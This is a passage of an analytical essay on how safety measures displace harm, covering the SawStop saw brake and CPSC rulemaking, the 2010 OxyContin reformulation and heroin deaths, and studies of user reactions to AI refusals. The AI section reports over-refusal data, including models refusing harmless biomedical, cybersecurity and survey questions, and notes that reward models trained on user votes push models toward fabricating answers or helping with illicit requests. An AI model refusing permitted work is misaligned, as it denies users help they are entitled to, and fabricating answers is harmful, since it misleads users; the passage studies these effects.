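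The makers refused the brake but were still sued. In April 2005 Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor, badly injured his hand on a $179 Ryobi saw. A jury found him 35% at fault but still awarded him $1.5 million, after Gass testified that the brake would have added less than $150 to the price. *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (Torruella, 2011) upheld the verdict.

ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* reports Stanley Black & Decker's claim that it, Bosch and Ryobi all asked for licenses in 2009, and that this time SawStop was the one that refused, because it feared losing sales of its own saws. If this is true, the refusal made business sense for SawStop but kept the brake out of cheaper saws.

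### Sales and prices

SawStop had sold 2,000 industrial saws by May 2006, which it called 10% of the market, according to Connecticut Public (2006). It presumably meant the market for large workshop saws, because its share of all US table saw shipments that year was at most 0.25%. *Revised Final Table Saws Market Research Report* (Israel, Baumann and Baxter, 2016) gives the total as 800,000.

The company later added smaller models and now says woodworkers use hundreds of thousands of its saws worldwide. CPSC estimated that Americans had about 10 million table saws in 2021. Even if every SawStop were in the United States, 200,000 to 900,000 of them would be 2% to 9% of that total.

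CPSC's 2023 figures show how the price compares for the three main types of table saw. Bench saws are portable, contractor saws are larger, and cabinet saws are the heavy machines found in workshops. The last column is CPSC's estimate of what injuries cost over the life of an average saw, including pain and suffering.

| | Share of saws sold | Cheapest saw of any brand | Cheapest SawStop | Injury cost per saw |
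|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 79% | $139 | $900 | $3,503 |
| Contractor | 12–15% | $599 | $1,999 | $5,750 |
| Cabinet | 6–9% | $1,399 | $2,899 | $12,865 |

A SawStop costs more than six times as much as the cheapest bench saw, but about twice as much as the cheapest cabinet saw. These ratios overstate how much the brake adds to the price, since the cheapest saws are also worse in other ways. They still help explain why SawStop started with cabinet saws, where the brake added proportionally less to the price.

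### The proposed mandate

Gass petitioned CPSC in April 2003 to require a brake like his on all table saws. The commissioners granted the petition in July 2006, but four days later the commission no longer had enough members to act on it. CPSC opened the rulemaking in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in November 2023. The rule would have required every new table saw to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimeters into a probe moving at one meter per second.

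CPSC counted about 49,000 medically treated blade injuries a year and put their cost at $3.97 billion. Amputations were 9% of the injuries and 55% of the cost. CPSC estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It calculated that range as if the brake would prevent all of the injury cost, although elsewhere in the same document it assumes 90%. At 90%, the range is about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

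The price of the cheapest saws would have more than doubled, to $400 or more, and CPSC expected total sales to fall by 17% to 50%. Some people who couldn't afford a new saw might have used a more dangerous tool instead. In CPSC's worst case, bench saw sales would have fallen by 57%. The displacement formula from the first section implies that the rule would then have increased injury costs only if the substitutes were, on average, about two-thirds more dangerous than an ordinary table saw. That seems unlikely, since many of these people would have hired a professional or kept their old saw.

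Toolmakers argued that buyers could already choose the brake. Susan Young, who represented several of them, said in NPR's *If Table Saws Can Be Safer, Why Aren't They?* (2011) that many people wouldn't want to pay for it. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that speaks for small businesses, warned in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that most or all small manufacturers would have to leave the market. Only about 66 of the 437 public comments on the 2017 proposal supported regulation. Some opponents owned a SawStop but wanted other people to have a choice.

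SawStop's campaign for a mandate doesn't seem to have hurt the company the way the 2000 agreement hurt Smith & Wesson. Woodworkers had a working product to judge, and saws matter much less than guns in American politics.

### Patents and the end of the rule

The hardest objection to answer was that the man asking for the mandate owned the patents. Susan Orenga of the toolmakers' association told NPR that no manufacturer should ask the government to require its own technology, because that would create a monopoly (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). Under a mandate, a competitor without its own design would have to pay whatever SawStop charged or stop selling table saws.

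SawStop had made this worry more credible by filing a complaint against Bosch with the US International Trade Commission. Bosch had developed a bench saw with its own way of pulling the blade out of reach, which left the blade undamaged and used a $100 cartridge that worked twice. The commission found that Bosch had infringed two patents and blocked imports of the saw in January 2017. CPSC proposed its mandate less than four months later.

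CPSC replied that its rule set a maximum depth of cut and let manufacturers choose how to meet it. It also planned to give them three years to comply, and pointed to Felder, whose different system pulls the blade down before a hand reaches it. But Felder's saw costs more than $25,000, so the example did little to reassure a company selling saws for $200.

In February 2024 SawStop, by then owned by the German company TTS, offered to share one remaining key patent if the rule passed, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. Stanley Black & Decker wanted a broader promise to license the technology on fair and reasonable terms. SawStop would have given up less by sharing the patent in 2024 than in 2003, since some of its patents had already expired. Offering to share all the patents at the start would have answered the monopoly objection much better,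 but it would also have given away most of what the company had to sell.

CPSC, under new leadership, announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) objects to rules that limit consumer choice or favor foreign competitors. The withdrawal became formal on September 29, and any new attempt has to begin with a new proposal (Federal Register (2025)). CPSC later listed the withdrawal among its achievements, saying it had "prevented a would-be table saw monopoly." Monopoly was a reasonable concern for cheap saws in the first years of a mandate, but it becomes less reasonable as the remaining patents expire.

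### Who pays for the brake

When a saw's owner is also its user, nearly all of the brake's benefit goes to the owner. Medical bills, which insurers often pay, make up only about 4% of CPSC's injury costs, and the rest is lost work and pain. If the brake prevents 90% of the cost, it is worth about $3,150 to the average owner of a bench saw. Most buyers still choose an ordinary saw, although the price difference in the table is $761, about a quarter of that value.

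Many buyers probably think their own risk is below average. At CPSC's injury rates, a bench saw has roughly a 6% chance of causing a medically treated injury over ten years, and about a 0.5% chance of causing an amputation. A hobbyist who uses the saw a few weekends a year may well face less than a quarter of the average risk, in which case the brake isn't worth $761. Others just believe they are careful. Many commenters told CPSC that users should rely on common sense and accept the risk.

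An institution with many saws can't dismiss the risk so easily. Suppose a school district owns 20 cabinet saws and keeps them for 24 years. At CPSC's average rate, it should expect one or two injuries at about $80,000 each, and brakes would prevent about $107,000 of that cost. If brakes add $1,500 to the price of each saw, the district spends an extra $30,000. It saves money overall if insurance premiums and lawsuits make it bear at least 28% of the injury cost. Students are beginners, so the real risk may be higher.

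CPSC's figures don't separate schools and businesses from hobbyists, but SawStop's early sales fit this reasoning. Its only model in 2006 cost more than $4,000 fully equipped, and most cabinet saws need wiring that ordinary homes lack, so the first customers were probably workshops, schools and committed hobbyists. Some may have chosen the saw as much for its quality as for the brake.

Employers don't always buy the safer saw, though. Osorio's employer had bought the $179 Ryobi at Home Depot when SawStop sold only large, expensive saws. The employer pays for the brake, but it protects the employees' fingers. In the United States, an injured worker can usually claim workers' compensation but can't sue the employer, and a small firm's insurance premiums may barely depend on which saw it uses. Federal workplace rules don't require the brake. A small contractor may therefore have less reason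 to pay for it than a hobbyist who will use the saw himself.

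## The 2010 reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller containing the opioid oxycodone. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was harder to misuse. Misuse fell, but heroin deaths began to climb almost immediately. This case of displacement is unusually well measured because economists have since tried to estimate how much harm the new pill prevented and how much it shifted to heroin.

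### Why users turned to heroin

The new pill contains the same drug at the same price but resists tampering, so P and L were both close to zero for a patient who took it as prescribed. For people who misused the old pill, L could be most of what they wanted from it.

OxyContin users couldn't keep buying the old version. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, working paper 2018, journal version 2019) reports that Purdue stopped shipping it on August 5, 2010, and shipped only the new one from August 9, without public notice. Pharmacies soon ran down their stock. The old version made up about 7% of OxyContin prescriptions by January 2011 and less than 1% by that December. Some people found ways to defeat the new pill, but this took far more effort than unplugging a seat belt interlock.

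Heroin has similar effects and was easy to get. Evans and colleagues estimate that the inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram fell from over $3,000 in 1981 to under $500 by 2012. Dealers had also spread from big cities to suburbs and rural areas, which made switching easier. Because heroin is illegal, no regulator could make its sellers add safeguards.

### Comparing states

If the new pill pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) tested this in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, using a national household survey and records of all US deaths. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who reported misusing OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island.

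Before 2010, heroin death rates were nearly the same in states with high and low OxyContin misuse, and followed the same trend. They diverged the year after the reformulation. For each extra percentage point of earlier misuse in a state, misuse fell by 0.8 points more, and there were 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. Misuse averaged 0.84% in the half of states with the highest rates and 0.45% in the other half. The estimate therefore implies about one extra heroin death per 100,000 people in the high-misuse half, which is roughly equal to the national heroin death rate in 2008 and 2009.

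The national heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues calculate that it would have risen by only 21% without the reformulation, which would make the reformulation responsible for as much as 80% of the increase. The 80% is best read as an upper estimate, because they had to estimate what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state exists.

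Among other changes around 2010, Florida was closing its "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone, and other states were setting up databases to track prescriptions. The heroin estimate barely changes when the calculation accounts for the databases. It is 2.7 without Florida, and 2.2 without Florida and two states whose residents often bought pills there. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths but misuse of painkillers in general did not, which is hard to explain by a policy aimed at all opioids.

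The survey data are weaker evidence, because people underreport drug use and the state figures are noisy. When the researchers measured earlier misuse with the 2008–2009 survey alone, the estimate fell by half, to 1.3. They attribute the drop partly to noise, and the 2004–2005 survey alone gives 2.7. The direction of the effect seems solid, but its size could easily be considerably smaller than the main estimate.

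The effect on total overdose deaths is much less certain. Alpert and colleagues conclude that the switch to heroin and other drugs completely undid the benefits of the new pill. Their main estimate is 1.3 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point of a state's earlier misuse rate, but the margin of error runs from about four fewer deaths to seven more. It is hard to tell how many prescription opioid deaths the new pill prevented, partly because those deaths were already rising faster in high-misuse states before 2010. The data show no sign of a net reduction in deaths in the first three years, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

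### Dating the change to the month

Evans and colleagues used monthly and quarterly data to find when the trends changed. They tried each date from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point and chose the one where the trends before and after differed most clearly. This was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a clear downturn in the same quarter, so doctors don't seem to have suddenly become more cautious about opioids in general.

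They then divided the states into four groups, by how much oxycodone pharmacies and other suppliers had received before the switch and by how common heroin deaths had been, a proxy for how easy heroin was to find. The table converts their estimates into deaths per month per 10 million people two years after the switch, compared with the number expected if the earlier trend had continued. Just before the switch, the national averages were about 8 for heroin and 46 for other opioids.

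| Oxycodone supply and heroin availability before the switch | Heroin deaths | Other opioid deaths | Deaths from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxycodone, low heroin | +2 | −13 | −11 |
| High oxycodone, low heroin | +6 | −23 | −18 |
| Low oxycodone, high heroin | +2 | −13 | −11 |
| High oxycodone, high heroin | +12 | −8 | +2 |

The last column isn't always the sum of the other two because some deaths involve both kinds of drug. The most useful comparison is between the two groups with a high supply of oxycodone. Deaths fell well below the earlier trend where heroin was scarce, but did not fall where it was common. The +2 is too small to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. Whether the reformulation saved lives seems to have depended on how easily people could get heroin.

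The table also fits poorly with the paper's best-known claim, that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death". In three of the four groups, combined deaths grew more slowly after the switch. The claim rests on a national test that found no clear break in the combined trend, and failing to find a break is weaker evidence than showing the two effects cancel out. Adding data from 2013 and 2014, when the much stronger opioid fentanyl was spreading, slightly lowers the number of deaths apparently avoided.

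Florida's crackdown on its clinics is the main alternative explanation for this study's results too. In 2009 the state received a quarter of all US oxycodone shipments, and people drove there from as far away as Ohio to buy pills. But most of the crackdown took effect in the second half of 2011, about a year after heroin deaths began to rise. From August 2010 to the end of 2014, heroin deaths rose 4.5-fold in states whose residents probably used Florida's clinics and 3.5-fold in the rest. Evans and colleagues conclude that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in the first group.

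### Did users move to other pills instead?

Besides heroin, the alternatives to reformulated OxyContin included many legal pills that contained oxycodone or similar opioids and had no protection against tampering. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues argue in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (2024) that studies of OxyContin have paid too little attention to these pills. In West Virginia, which had the highest rate of opioid prescribing in the country from 2006 to 2011, most of the pills shipped were hydrocodone or generic oxycodone.

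Their study covers 9,419 opioid deaths in the state from 2005 to 2020. It compares how well two dates explain the shift from prescription opioids to heroin and fentanyl: the arrival of the new OxyContin and the peak in total pill shipments a year later. The later date fits better, which suggests that the shrinking supply of all pills mattered more than the change to one brand.

This is a reasonable challenge, but the evidence is fairly thin. The two dates are only a year apart, the difference in fit is modest, and each model allows only one turning point, although both events could have pushed people toward heroin. West Virginia may also be unusual, since its residents had so many other pills available.

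Lundstrom and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Zhang and Guth, which found that most OxyContin users moved to generic oxycodone and that deaths from illegal opioids began rising nearly two years after the switch. That timing conflicts with the September 2010 date for heroin. Another study they cite, based on insurance and death records, found a small drop in OxyContin overdoses but no effect on overdoses overall.

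If Zhang and Guth are right, the new pill still led users to switch, but mostly to a product about as dangerous as the old one. For most users who left, the added harm per user, *a*, would then be near zero. The reformulation would have achieved little, but it would not have been the main cause of the heroin epidemic.

### The block on generic copies

Purdue's patent protection for the old pill was running out in 2013, and other companies wanted to sell generic copies. That April, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) determined that Purdue had withdrawn the old pill for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and refused to approve copies of it. The FDA also allowed Purdue to label the new pill as abuse-deterrent.

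Without this decision, cheaper copies of the old pill could have come onto the market. Patients who took their medicine as prescribed gained little from the new version, so they and their insurers would have had good reason to choose the copies. People who wanted to misuse the drug could then have obtained them too. The decision kept out the closest legal rival, but it also protected Purdue from cheaper competition.

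The block didn't cover heroin or generic pills that weren't copies of OxyContin. It also came more than two and a half years after the switch, when many of the people most likely to move to heroin had probably done so. Neither of the two main studies can measure the block's effect, since Alpert and colleagues have data only to 2013 and the main estimates by Evans and colleagues stop in 2012.

### Putting numbers into the displacement formula

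Evans and colleagues report enough figures to roughly apply the displacement formula from the first section. They estimate that 0.15% of people who use pain medicines recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. Moving from pills to heroin therefore raises the yearly risk by 0.35 percentage points, which is *a* in the formula. In a survey they cite of OxyContin users in treatment, about a third responded to the new pill by switching drugs, and about 70% of those who switched chose heroin, so *d* is roughly 23%.

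The most the new pill could do for everyone else is remove their whole risk, which would make h 0.15 points. The net gain would then be

(0.77 × 0.15) − (0.23 × 0.35) = 0.035 percentage points

or 35 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 original users. If the pill removed only half of that risk, the result would be about 23 more deaths. To break even, it would have to remove about 70% of the risk for the people who didn't turn to heroin, which is a lot to ask of a pill that people can still misuse by taking too many.

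People in treatment are probably heavier users than most, so 23% may be too high. Evans and colleagues assume that at most 10% of recreational users move to heroin in a given year. If d is 10%, the pill has to remove only about a quarter of the risk for users who don't switch to heroin to break even. The formula can't show whether the reformulation saved lives, because modest changes in d and h reverse the answer.

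The value of *a* also changed over time. Suppose fentanyl doubled the yearly death rate among heroin users to 1%. Then *a* would be 0.85 percentage points, and even if only 10% of users left, the pill would have to remove 63% of the risk to those who stayed.

Later research suggests that something like this happened. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states for longer and found that the reformulation had led illegal drug markets to grow and evolve. *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, an NBER summary of their work, concludes that overall overdose rates rose in places where people had misused OxyContin, a worse result than the rough balance in the earlier studies. But over a longer period, other causes are more likely to make states' overdose rates diverge, and fentanyl may have reached some regions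 first for reasons unrelated to OxyContin.

A growing illegal market can also harm people who never used OxyContin, but the formula counts only harm to a product's original users.

### Existing users and people who might have started later

The survey of people in treatment describes existing users, many of whom were dependent on opioids and would put up with a lot of cost and danger to replace the old pill. Someone who had never misused OxyContin had no habit to maintain, so L was close to zero for that person, who had much less reason to look for a heroin dealer.

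Alpert and colleagues suggest that the new pill might therefore do more good in the long run, by keeping people from starting. In one survey, 79% of people who had used heroin in the past month said they had used pain medicines recreationally before they tried heroin. But fewer than 1% of those who had used pain medicines recreationally in the past year said they had ever tried heroin.

At the death rates above, the new pill has to keep two or three people from misusing pills to offset each existing user it drives to heroin. That seems achievable over a decade or two, especially since some of those people would otherwise have moved on to heroin. But the harm to existing users comes before the benefit, and it could continue for many years, since people who die from heroin do so an average of five to ten years after they start.

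Evans and colleagues estimated that the reformulation might eventually prevent only about 120 opioid and heroin deaths a year. More than 10,000 Americans died from heroin in 2014. The estimate assumes that heroin gets no deadlier, and the researchers expected a smaller benefit if dealers kept adding fentanyl to it.

No study has directly counted the people who never started because of the new pill. Alpert and colleagues found that heroin deaths also rose among people under 25 in the more exposed states, though less than among people aged 25 to 64. Some of the younger group were probably too young to have misused the old pill for long, but others may already have been dependent on it in 2010, so the finding doesn't show whether the new pill protected people who came later.

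## Experiments on how users respond to AI refusals

People strongly prefer an answer from an AI model to a refusal, even when the answer is false or the person asking has bad intentions. It is much less clear how many stop using a model because it refuses. Most experiments ask people what they think of a refusal right after reading it, and the study that comes closest to measuring whether people leave found a clear effect in only about half of its samples.

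### Votes in Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch sorted 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing.

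Ethical refusals cite safety, law or morality. Technical refusals cite an inability to do the task, for example because the model has no access to today's gold price. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. After adjustment for factors including the models involved and the length of the answers, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

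Pasch suggests that users resent being told their request is improper. But some of the gap could also come from differences in the prompts that lead to each kind of refusal. Users may be comparing a technical refusal with a gold price that the other model made up, and an ethical refusal with exactly what they asked for.

Users were only slightly more forgiving when a refusal looked justified. About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. These refusals won 7% of the time, compared with 11% for refusals of flagged prompts. Even when the tool flagged a prompt as illicit, the refusal won only 15% of the time and lost 34% of the time.

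Arena users give up nothing by voting for a rival, so S is zero in the buyer's condition. They also see the rival's answer on the same screen, so they know exactly what the refusal withheld. Someone who uses a single model sees only the refusal, and may assume that other models would refuse too. Arena voters are volunteers, and many are probably there to test models. The 4% win rate is therefore probably close to a worst case. Ethical refusals were only 2.7% of all answers, so if each one lowers the chance of winning by 37 points, together they would lower a typical model's overall win rate by about one point.

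### Partial help and other ways to refuse

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of a refusal matters. They collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people in the United States. Each participant read eight exchanges with a chatbot and imagined having a harmless motive in four and a malicious one in the other four. For example, a person asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee table book or looking for material to offend people with. Four responses were full answers, and the other four each used a different style of refusal.

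The table converts the study's estimates into average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Response | Satisfaction | Willingness to keep using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Partial help: general information without usable details | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Refusal that points to a related, safer topic | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Plain refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 |

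Partial help removed about 59% of the loss in satisfaction that a plain refusal caused, while an explanation removed about 22%. But the researchers defined partial help as a deliberately vague answer that doesn't mention withholding anything. The raters in *Refuse without Refusal* would have counted many such answers as refusals. Participants also didn't have to use the information. A user who did would eventually notice that the important part was missing, and might then trust the model less, as with the hidden limit planned for Fable 5.

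Openly refusing and then suggesting a safer, related topic is more honest than giving partial help, but it scored 1.3 points lower on satisfaction. Some of that gap may reflect less useful content, though some probably comes from admitting the refusal.

Participants with harmless motives seem to have minded refusals more. The coefficients in the study's regression add up to a drop in satisfaction after a plain refusal of about 3.9 points for harmless motives and 3.0 for malicious ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, but they leave out their regression's separate penalty for refusing a harmless user or helping a malicious one. The participants were only acting, though, and real fraudsters may be more frustrated or may try another AI model.

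The questions were also mild, such as how vaccines work, so many of the refusals must have looked absurd. People might accept a refusal more readily when the request is plainly dangerous.

Developers mostly use the refusal styles that people liked least. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word refusals, found that 70% of them included an ethical reason and 23% included no reason. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found that the models used partial help less often than the other styles.

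### Rare and frequent refusals

A model can also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Their 599 participants each read 18 questions and answers on subjects such as health and law. One group saw no refusals, and the other four saw either two or four refusals, with or without an explanation. The explanation was either that the model had found too little information or that the information conflicted. Half of the remaining answers were true and half were false.

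Participants were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. No participant had to act on a false answer, which probably made them more satisfied with false answers than someone choosing a medicine would be.

An explanation raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale, which is still very low. With frequent refusals, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users who first take an explanation as a sign of caution may see it as an excuse by the fourth time.

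Two explained refusals in 18 answers lowered users' average satisfaction with the whole session only slightly, from 3.38 to 3.21. The refusals didn't make users think the remaining answers were any more accurate. Refusing a request because it is dangerous might lower satisfaction more, since users in the Arena penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

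Over-refusal rates depend heavily on the subject. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social issues and found refusal rates of 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6% of the conversations, Claude Fable 5 refused 0.5%, and the other 18 models refused none.

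Biology and cybersecurity are very different, especially for Anthropic's models. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused nearly every case on a benchmark of rare-disease diagnosis, while Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none. The fallback to an older model didn't help, because none of the 1,945 questions Fable 5 refused across the study's benchmarks went to another model. For a user in that position, L is the whole value of the answer.

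*GlobeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models can simulate environments in text, shows how much refusal rates can change from one release to the next. The rate fell from 80% of items for Fable 5 to 41% for Fable 5.1, and from 64% for Opus 5 to 41% for Opus 5.5. Almost all of these refusals cited restrictions on cybersecurity content, and no other company's models refused any items.

Newer releases don't always refuse less. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a gamble and a sure payment. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused, but Opus 5.5 refused up to a third of the questions in one version that gave no background. In another version, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure payment came first, so it was probably reacting to the wording.

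The 2% in the first section's example is therefore reasonable for someone with everyday questions but far too low for someone diagnosing rare diseases. Researchers chose the prompts, so none of these figures is a share of ordinary traffic.

### Blocking harmful and harmless requests

Refusal counts from *BioFirewall* (2026) give a rough idea of how many harmless requests a model refuses for each harmful one. *BioFirewall* tested models on 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Opus 4.8 refused 71% of the toxin stand-ins and 18% of the harmless sequences, Sonnet 5 refused 57% and 37%, and Haiku 4.5 refused none. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

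| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 1,782 of 9,900 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 3,663 of 9,900 | 64 |

If each harmless request is worth $1 to the user, Opus 4.8's refusals are worthwhile only if the average harmful request would have done more than $25 of damage. That is a low bar for a biological weapon and a high one for a rude joke. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, Opus 4.8 would block only about 2.3 harmless requests for each harmful one. A strict filter therefore makes more sense in a field where many requests are dangerous. (In the original test, the models were supposed to screen the sequences for danger, so refusing a toxin stand-in was itself unhelpful. The counts show only how well their refusals separate the two groups.)

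Opus 4.8 blocked more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than Sonnet 5, so a developer can sometimes improve both by improving the model's judgment. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found large differences in judgment among 19 models on questions about protein design. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95% on the same prompts. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating dangerous proteins from harmless ones but ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at separating them than earlier versions and caught no more of the dangerous ones.

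Training can improve that judgment. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that models trained for safety rarely explore a harmful reading of a prompt in their reasoning, and that when they do, the final answer tends to become harmful too. They rewarded a small model for exploring the harmful reading in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. The resulting model balanced safety against over-refusal better than the other open models of its size that they tested. The method has not been shown to work equally well on the largest models.

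### User ratings as a training signal

Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. They then adjust the AI model so that its answers score higher. If the raters dislike refusals, the AI model learns to refuse less, including when it should refuse.

A common type of reward model gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

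1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Ethical refusals in Pasch's data lost 51% of comparisons and won 8%. Excluding ties, the other answer won about 86% of the time, which corresponds to a score 1.85 higher than the refusal's. For prompts that the moderation tool flagged as illicit, the gap was only about 0.8, but it still favored the other answer. A reward model trained only on these votes would push the AI model toward helping with illegal requests too. Training on ratings like those in Nahar and colleagues' experiment would lead the AI model to make up an answer when it doesn't know one.

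Developers can supplement user votes with automated judges, which Kim and Kumar used to score answers to harmful prompts for safety and answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness. Such judges have their own bias. Pasch (2025) found in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than human users did.

Reward models also disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues tested six, including an AI judge. On requests that looked harmful, two ranked a full answer first whatever the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. Many ranked partial help below every other style of refusal, although people liked that style best. A developer's choice of reward model can therefore make an AI model more compliant or more prone to over-refusal.

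### Whether users leave

We can't tell from a low rating whether someone changed products. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how willing they were to keep using the chatbot, but answering "very unlikely" had no consequences, and participants had no account or saved work to give up.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the chat logs of 15 models to test whether a refusal made the user less likely to send another message. AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did in these two cases.

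Thirteen samples, each covering one model in one set of conversations, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version.

Comparing refused and answered conversations without adjusting for the prompt can be badly misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the model does. For the model Koala-13b, the adjustment shrinks the gap from 21 points to about 3.

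The effect also depends on who is using the model. In general traffic, a refusal by GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points, compared with 2.9 in a sample with many risky prompts, perhaps because people who send such prompts expect refusals and try again. In a sample of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request, so these users stayed in the conversation despite being dissatisfied.

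Even the GPT-4o figure for general traffic implies a small total effect. If 2% of conversations began with a refusal and each refusal raised the chance of ending early by 7.6 percentage points, about 0.15% of all conversations would end early because of refusals. Ending a conversation is also much less serious than leaving a product, since the user may open a new chat an hour later. But a few bad experiences could add up over months, and Kireyev's method can't detect that. The logs come from older models on research-oriented sites, whose users may behave differently from paying customers.

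Kireyev cites a 2020 study by Li and colleagues that looked at long-term departures from a banking chatbot. About 45% of these departures came after a single failure to make progress, and 90% came after three or fewer. These figures don't show how many customers had the same failures and stayed, and failing to complete a banking task is different from refusing a request for safety reasons.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to model how users would divide among competing products. Closed models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same refusal rules, closed models could gain share. The result is consistent with the idea that refusals send some users to unconstrained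 rivals, but the shares come from a model of users' choices, not from records of users switching.

None of these AI studies followed the same people from one product to another. A developer could randomly give some accounts a filter that over-refuses less often and check six months later how many were still active. Kireyev points out that experiments with refusal rules can involve deliberately answering risky prompts, but a test limited to clearly harmless requests would avoid most of that problem.

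## Stable Diffusion 2.0, Replika and Character.AI after new limits

The image generator Stable Diffusion and the chatbot apps Replika and Character.AI all added safety limits after people had got used to the products without them. Stable Diffusion's users could keep the old version. Many Replika users grieved, and the company soon restored what it had removed for customers who had joined before the change. Character.AI closed its main feature to teenagers, and some of them moved to small apps with hardly any safeguards. None of the three companies seems to have published how many users left because of the limits, so most of the evidence comes from complaints, partial usage figures and rivals' accounts.

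### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. Its developer, Stability AI, published the first version's weights in August 2022, so anyone could run it on their own computer. Version 2.0 followed in November. Fortune (2022) reported that version 2.0 produced larger and noticeably better images, but that users found it harder to make sexual images or pictures of celebrities.

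Stable Diffusion 2.0 didn't refuse prompts, but it drew nudity badly whatever the prompt because Stability AI had filtered most nudity out of the training images. A detector scored each image by how likely it was to be unsafe. Microsoft's catalog page for the next version, 2.1, lists a cutoff of 0.1 and describes it as conservative. If the scores are accurate, an image just above that cutoff has about a 90% chance of being harmless, so a filter this strict removes many ordinary pictures.

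Users also complained about having to rethink how they wrote prompts, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*. Adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular way to get fantasy art, no longer worked. Many users assumed that Stability AI had deleted Rutkowski's work, since he had publicly objected to AI copies of his style. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied this. According to The Decoder, he blamed a new text encoder, the part of the system that turns a prompt into numbers the image model can use. Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's encoder with one trained on public data, which responded differently to artists' names.

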